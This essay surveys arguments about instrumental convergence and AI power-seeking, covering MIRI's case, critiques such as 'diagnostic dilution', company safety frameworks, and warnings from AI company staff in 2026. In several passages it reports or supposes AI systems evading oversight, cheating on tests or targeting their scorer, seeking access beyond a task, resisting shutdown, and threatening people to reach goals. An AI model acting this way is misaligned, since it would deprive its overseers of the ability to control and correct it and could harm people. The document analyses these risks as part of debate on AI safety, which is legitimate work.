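The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the closest thing to an official scientific view. Its second edition, published in February 2026, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. According to the report, the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously, and experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. This assessment predates the incidents of summer 2026.

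The leading companies' safety frameworks describe which AI abilities would call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 version tracks three: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It lists autonomous replication and undermining safeguards separately, as areas where the company wanted more research before setting firm thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds concerned weapons and automated AI research, but its 2026 *Risk Report* has a section, reviewed by METR, on misalignment in high-stakes settings.

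Google DeepMind came closest to the older argument. The September 2025 version of its framework includes an exploratory section on misalignment, with levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that it would undermine human control.

None of these frameworks treats power-seeking as the leading danger. But they are poor evidence of what the companies' researchers believe, because thresholds must be measurable, and abilities are easier to measure than motives. Even Google DeepMind's levels cover only whether a model *could* undermine control, not how likely it is to have a reason to do so.

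### The case of those who did not move

MIRI's argument has changed remarkably little. Its researchers wrote in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) that there is no reason to expect machines to share a human lust for power, but that nearly all goals are easier to meet with more resources. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, restated the case in five steps:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
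2. A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals.
3. Those goals will very probably be the wrong ones.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

Bensinger and colleagues support the first step by pointing out that once a task is automated, computers usually become far better at it than people. The program AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go from scratch and played better than any human within three days. They expect the same of general intelligence, and conclude that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods.

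Convergent subgoals matter most in the fourth step, where the danger has to follow from almost any wrong goal. A later passage of *The problem* says that most possible goals of a superintelligence would be very bad for humanity. It also warns against assuming that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones because we don't know the details. That warning is correct, but Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows applies to any argument from most *possible* goals, so this argument depends heavily on the third step.

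Yudkowsky and Soares defend that step at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't choose what an AI system will end up wanting, because they grow it through training rather than design it piece by piece. Evolution likewise selected people for eating nourishing food, and people later invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence would have equally strange tastes, and it could satisfy them better in a world without humans. Soares acts on this belief. In Gioino (2026), *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, he says there is a better than even chance that humanity doesn't have ten years left.

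Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that AI systems may have alien motivations but denies that this makes them lethal. Such a system can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter, and it does no harm if it would behave bizarrely only in situations it never meets. Developers therefore don't need to give it human values in every detail. But the inputs that matter include those where the system could take over, and developers can't safely test it on these.

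The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, object to the form of the argument. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard text for critics to answer and, as the title suggests, that no evidence could count against its predictions. One reader replied that it is unreasonable to insist on empirical evidence alone when the case is largely logical. Both sides overstate the point. Claims about which subgoals are useful can be matters of logic, but claims about what training produces are empirical, and researchers have begun to test them.

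### Diagnostic dilution

*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*, an essay on LessWrong, restates the complaint about possible goals as a named fallacy, diagnostic dilution. It illustrates the fallacy with a faulty estimate of how many children a stranger has. The number of children is a whole number that fits in 32 bits of computer memory, and almost all such numbers are greater than a million, which supposedly means that the stranger probably has more than a million children.

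The reasoning goes wrong by replacing a specific fact with a vaguer one. Let X be what we know (this is a number of children), Y something that follows from X (this is a 32-bit number), and A the conclusion (the number is above a million). We want P(A | X), the probability of A given X, but diagnostic dilution uses P(A | Y) instead.

The essay's main example is an AI that builds football stadiums. It has to deal with unreliable suppliers, negotiate with planners and decide where to spend money, so it looks like a system that pursues goals. According to the convergence thesis, such systems often try to eliminate agents that threaten them, which seems to imply that the stadium builder will too. But we inferred that it pursues goals by imagining what building a stadium involves, and building one doesn't obviously involve eliminating anyone.

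The essay's author sees two ways the conclusion could still hold. The AI might have to work under attack, for instance in a war, and so need to deal with threats. Or a capable system that pursues some goals might come to behave like goal-driven agents in general, even where its task doesn't require it. The author doubts the second. Coding models clearly try to write code that passes its tests, and they sometimes cheat, but the author had never seen one talk a user into an easier assignment or looser tests.

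This last observation is less convincing now, because the agents at OpenAI targeted the scorer itself in 2026. But they didn't manipulate users in the ways the essay lists, so the incident suggests that goal-driven behaviour can spread, though not without limit.

Readers who sided with MIRI gave three main answers:

- A stadium is too easy an example. People already know how to build one and can check the result. A task such as eliminating all disease might require AI systems that create further systems nobody understands.
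- Developers may fail to instil the right goal. An AI that wanted a stadium built, legally or not, might threaten the mayor or hire gangs to drive people off the land.
- Many tasks have no end. An AI told to run a stadium for as much income as possible could always use more of the world economy, perhaps by making tickets the standard currency.

The essay's author replied to the first that curing disease is a larger project of the same kind, still made up of science, negotiation and office politics. The reply to the second was that the example assumes only that the AI builds stadiums and doesn't specify what it wants. The third answer is better because Bostrom's argument depends on an open-ended goal, which Drexler hoped developers would avoid. But this answer limits the argument to systems with such goals.

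One reader tried to show mathematically that the fallacy can mislead us badly only in unusual cases:

P(X | Y) ≤ P(not A | Y) / P(not A | X)

Suppose that 1% of all goal-pursuing systems are harmless, but 90% of stadium builders are. Stadium builders can then make up at most about 1.1% (0.01/0.9) of goal-pursuing systems. The reader compared this to reporting a tiger in the garden as "a feline". That vague report is dangerously misleading only because tigers are a tiny share of the cats that vets deal with. The reader argued that systems that carry out long projects are *typical* of systems that pursue goals, so calling them goal-pursuing leaves out little information.

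The formula is right, but it can't settle the argument. The essayist replied that any particular task is a tiny part of all possible goal-directed behaviour, so the condition is easy to meet. Who is right depends on how one counts possible systems, and neither had a way to do that. The essay does establish that MIRI's argument needs another premise about how goals generalise, which may be true, as the essayist accepts.

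### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He has publicly made an argument similar to Omohundro's, that an agent able to set its own subgoals will find that gaining control helps with nearly all its other goals. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said any smart agent would soon develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He suggested building in something like a mother's care for her child, so that a machine with power over people would want to protect them. Bensinger and colleagues quote two of his estimates of the risk, 10% within 20 years and, from April 2024, more than 50%.

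Hinton changed his mind mainly because of the speed of progress. He had expected human-level AI to be 30 to 50 years away or more, but language models convinced him that it was much closer. He therefore took up the convergence argument when it began to look urgent, though nobody had found a new proof of it.

Bengio's path was similar. He already knew the argument in 2019, when he pressed LeCun to answer Russell's coffee example, but he has said that he took the danger seriously only after ChatGPT appeared. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without having goals of its own, and he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. That remedy makes sense only if an AI's goals are a large part of the danger. But Bengio describes convergence as only one of several ways a machine could acquire a drive to preserve itself, including imitation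 of people. Yudkowsky and colleagues count him among those who praised their book.

### The staff warnings of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, then estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, though he said the company was trying its best.

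Coxon warned of systems that could hack anything and "acquire real power and resources". This resembles Bostrom's list, but Coxon was describing what such systems will be *able* to do, and he gave no reason why they would try to do it. Hubinger didn't name a mechanism in his short statement either, but his earlier arguments about scheming rely on convergent subgoals, so that idea probably informs his estimate.

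Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research as saying in November that he saw a "maybe 20%" chance that misalignment would make normal life impossible within a year. His estimate covers people being dead or enslaved, but also collateral damage such as a major war. His warning would hold whether the misalignment came from convergent subgoals, an odd persona or a trained habit.

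The broadest warning came later that month in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources. They described a widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. Many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Their fears are based on tests in which models were hard to contain, so they don't depend on any theory of why the models behave as they do. We can't tell from the article how common these fears are, because its sources aren't a random sample of the staff.

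Together, the warnings are good evidence that people inside the companies have become more concerned about losing control of AI. None of the warnings cites convergent subgoals as the reason, so they are only weak evidence of a return to the older argument.

Many outsiders aren't persuaded. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) urged readers of the news site Zeteo to heed the warning signs, and the site commissioned an opposing essay from the technology critic Paris Marx. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products look more powerful and hides more ordinary harms. Wennerberg, who believes the researchers are sincere, blames the way they communicate: Hubinger mentioned human extinction as if sharing a fun fact, and Shlegeris buried it in dry qualifications.

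### Is the idea still doing hidden work?

If few recent warnings mention convergent subgoals, the idea may have faded, or people may take it so much for granted that they no longer state it. Arepo (2026) argues for the second explanation in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, an essay posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 October. Arepo, a pseudonym, says they are not an expert and have recently spent perhaps 200 to 300 hours studying AI safety.

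Arepo argues that the idea of convergent subgoals is one of many sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence, and that such predictions have rarely come true. Arepo also argues that the idea has been defined so vaguely that it may never have predicted anything, suspects that nobody can fix the definition, and considers the idea a poor guide to how AI systems behave even on the most charitable reading. Yet people in AI safety and effective altruism have absorbed it, according to Arepo, and it carries "a lot of implicit weight" when they predict an AI takeover. Arepo sees its influence in recent writing, including accounts of the Hugging Face attack, and fears that it diverts effort from better causes or even helps to justify warlike and nationalistic attitudes.

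The charge about definitions is too strong, because Turner and Tarsney each gave exact definitions and proved theorems from them. The Hugging Face attack also fits the definite prediction that agents will seek access when it helps with a task. But Arepo can fairly reply that most people who appeal to the idea of convergent subgoals don't say which definition they mean.

The claim about hidden weight is plausible but hard to check. Arepo bases it on strong impressions from a selection of the literature. The staff warnings are consistent with it, because someone who says a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone may be assuming that it would seek resources. But the warnings are equally consistent with the view that people can fear uncontrollable systems without holding any such theory. Checking the claim would require asking the people concerned, which no survey has done.

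### Why did attention move?

Public debate seems to have changed few minds directly. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner thought that the 2019 exchange between LeCun and Russell had little effect on anyone's opinion. Other explanations for the shift concern who works in the field, what they can study and who pays them.

In *Reform AI Alignment* (2022), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI, compared AI alignment to a religion with two branches. The "Orthodox" branch centered on Yudkowsky and MIRI, and Aaronson belonged to the newer "Reform" branch. He listed eight differences between them, five of which are the most relevant to convergent subgoals.

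| Subject | Orthodox, as Aaronson describes it | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A misaligned agent that deceives people while it works to destroy them | At least as much, people who use powerful AI as a weapon |
| Research on existing models | Of limited interest | One of the only ways to learn which safety ideas work |
| Speed | An AI turns from harmless to murderous in hours or days | A disaster that people see coming for decades and fail to prevent |
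| What intelligence can achieve | Enough to get whatever physical resources it needs | Limited without a power supply, machinery and probably human allies |
| Mainstream science | Too slow to help | Essential to win over |

Aaronson's impression, which he did not base on a count, was that Reform already included a large fraction of safety researchers in universities and industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, answered him point by point from the Orthodox side. He accepted the first two rows as roughly right but called the other three mischaracterisations. He said, for example, that even Yudkowsky had often spoken of six months rather than hours, and that Orthodox researchers would love mainstream scientists to join them. Kokotajlo thought that people might be able to destroy the world with AI about a year before AI could do so on its own. He put the chance that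 they would at 5%, and the risk from misaligned AI much higher.

Another reader compared his beliefs with the eight points and found he was Reform on five, Orthodox on two and neither on one. If many people are like him, the labels describe two sets of attitudes better than two groups of people, and someone could move from one set to the other without changing their mind about convergence.

In slides for a talk in Montenegro, Aaronson (2023) also offered a reason for the change. Scientists need either data or a clear mathematical theory to find out when they are wrong, and he maintained that alignment researchers had neither until very recently. He advised people to start wherever they could make progress, whatever they were worried about. Critics replied that nobody gets to experiment on a hostile superintelligence more than once, so the field especially needs theory for that case, where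 it has the least data.

The later history supports Aaronson's explanation. Researchers began to test language models for self-preservation and resource-seeking once the models could act as agents, which suggests that some had neglected the subject because they couldn't study it. But the models' behaviour may instead have given them a new reason to worry, and the timing fits both explanations.

The field's views may have shifted because machine learning researchers joined it, without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 80 of 100 early researchers accept the older argument, and 300 newcomers arrive, of whom 90 accept it. Support falls from 80% to 42.5%. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expresses the newcomers' outlook well. It rejects Yudkowsky's pessimism and calls alignment a machine learning problem that people can study scientifically as models improve. It also cites an estimate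 of only 300 full-time technical safety researchers, against 30,000 people at a single machine learning conference in 2021, so a small fraction of machine learning researchers could have transformed the field by joining it. But recruitment can't explain Clarke and colleagues' figure of 69%, which compares each respondent's view with their own earlier one.

Company interests could push in either direction. A company that sells AI has reason to prefer safety research that makes its products more reliable over arguments that it should stop. If Marx is right, it also gains from talk of apocalypse, which advertises how powerful its products are. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), which summarises the Axios report, describes staff who accuse management of putting the race ahead of safety. Their accusations are evidence of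 pressure on decisions about what to build and release, but they don't show that it changed anyone's beliefs about convergent subgoals, and Coxon and Hubinger were both willing to voice alarm in public.
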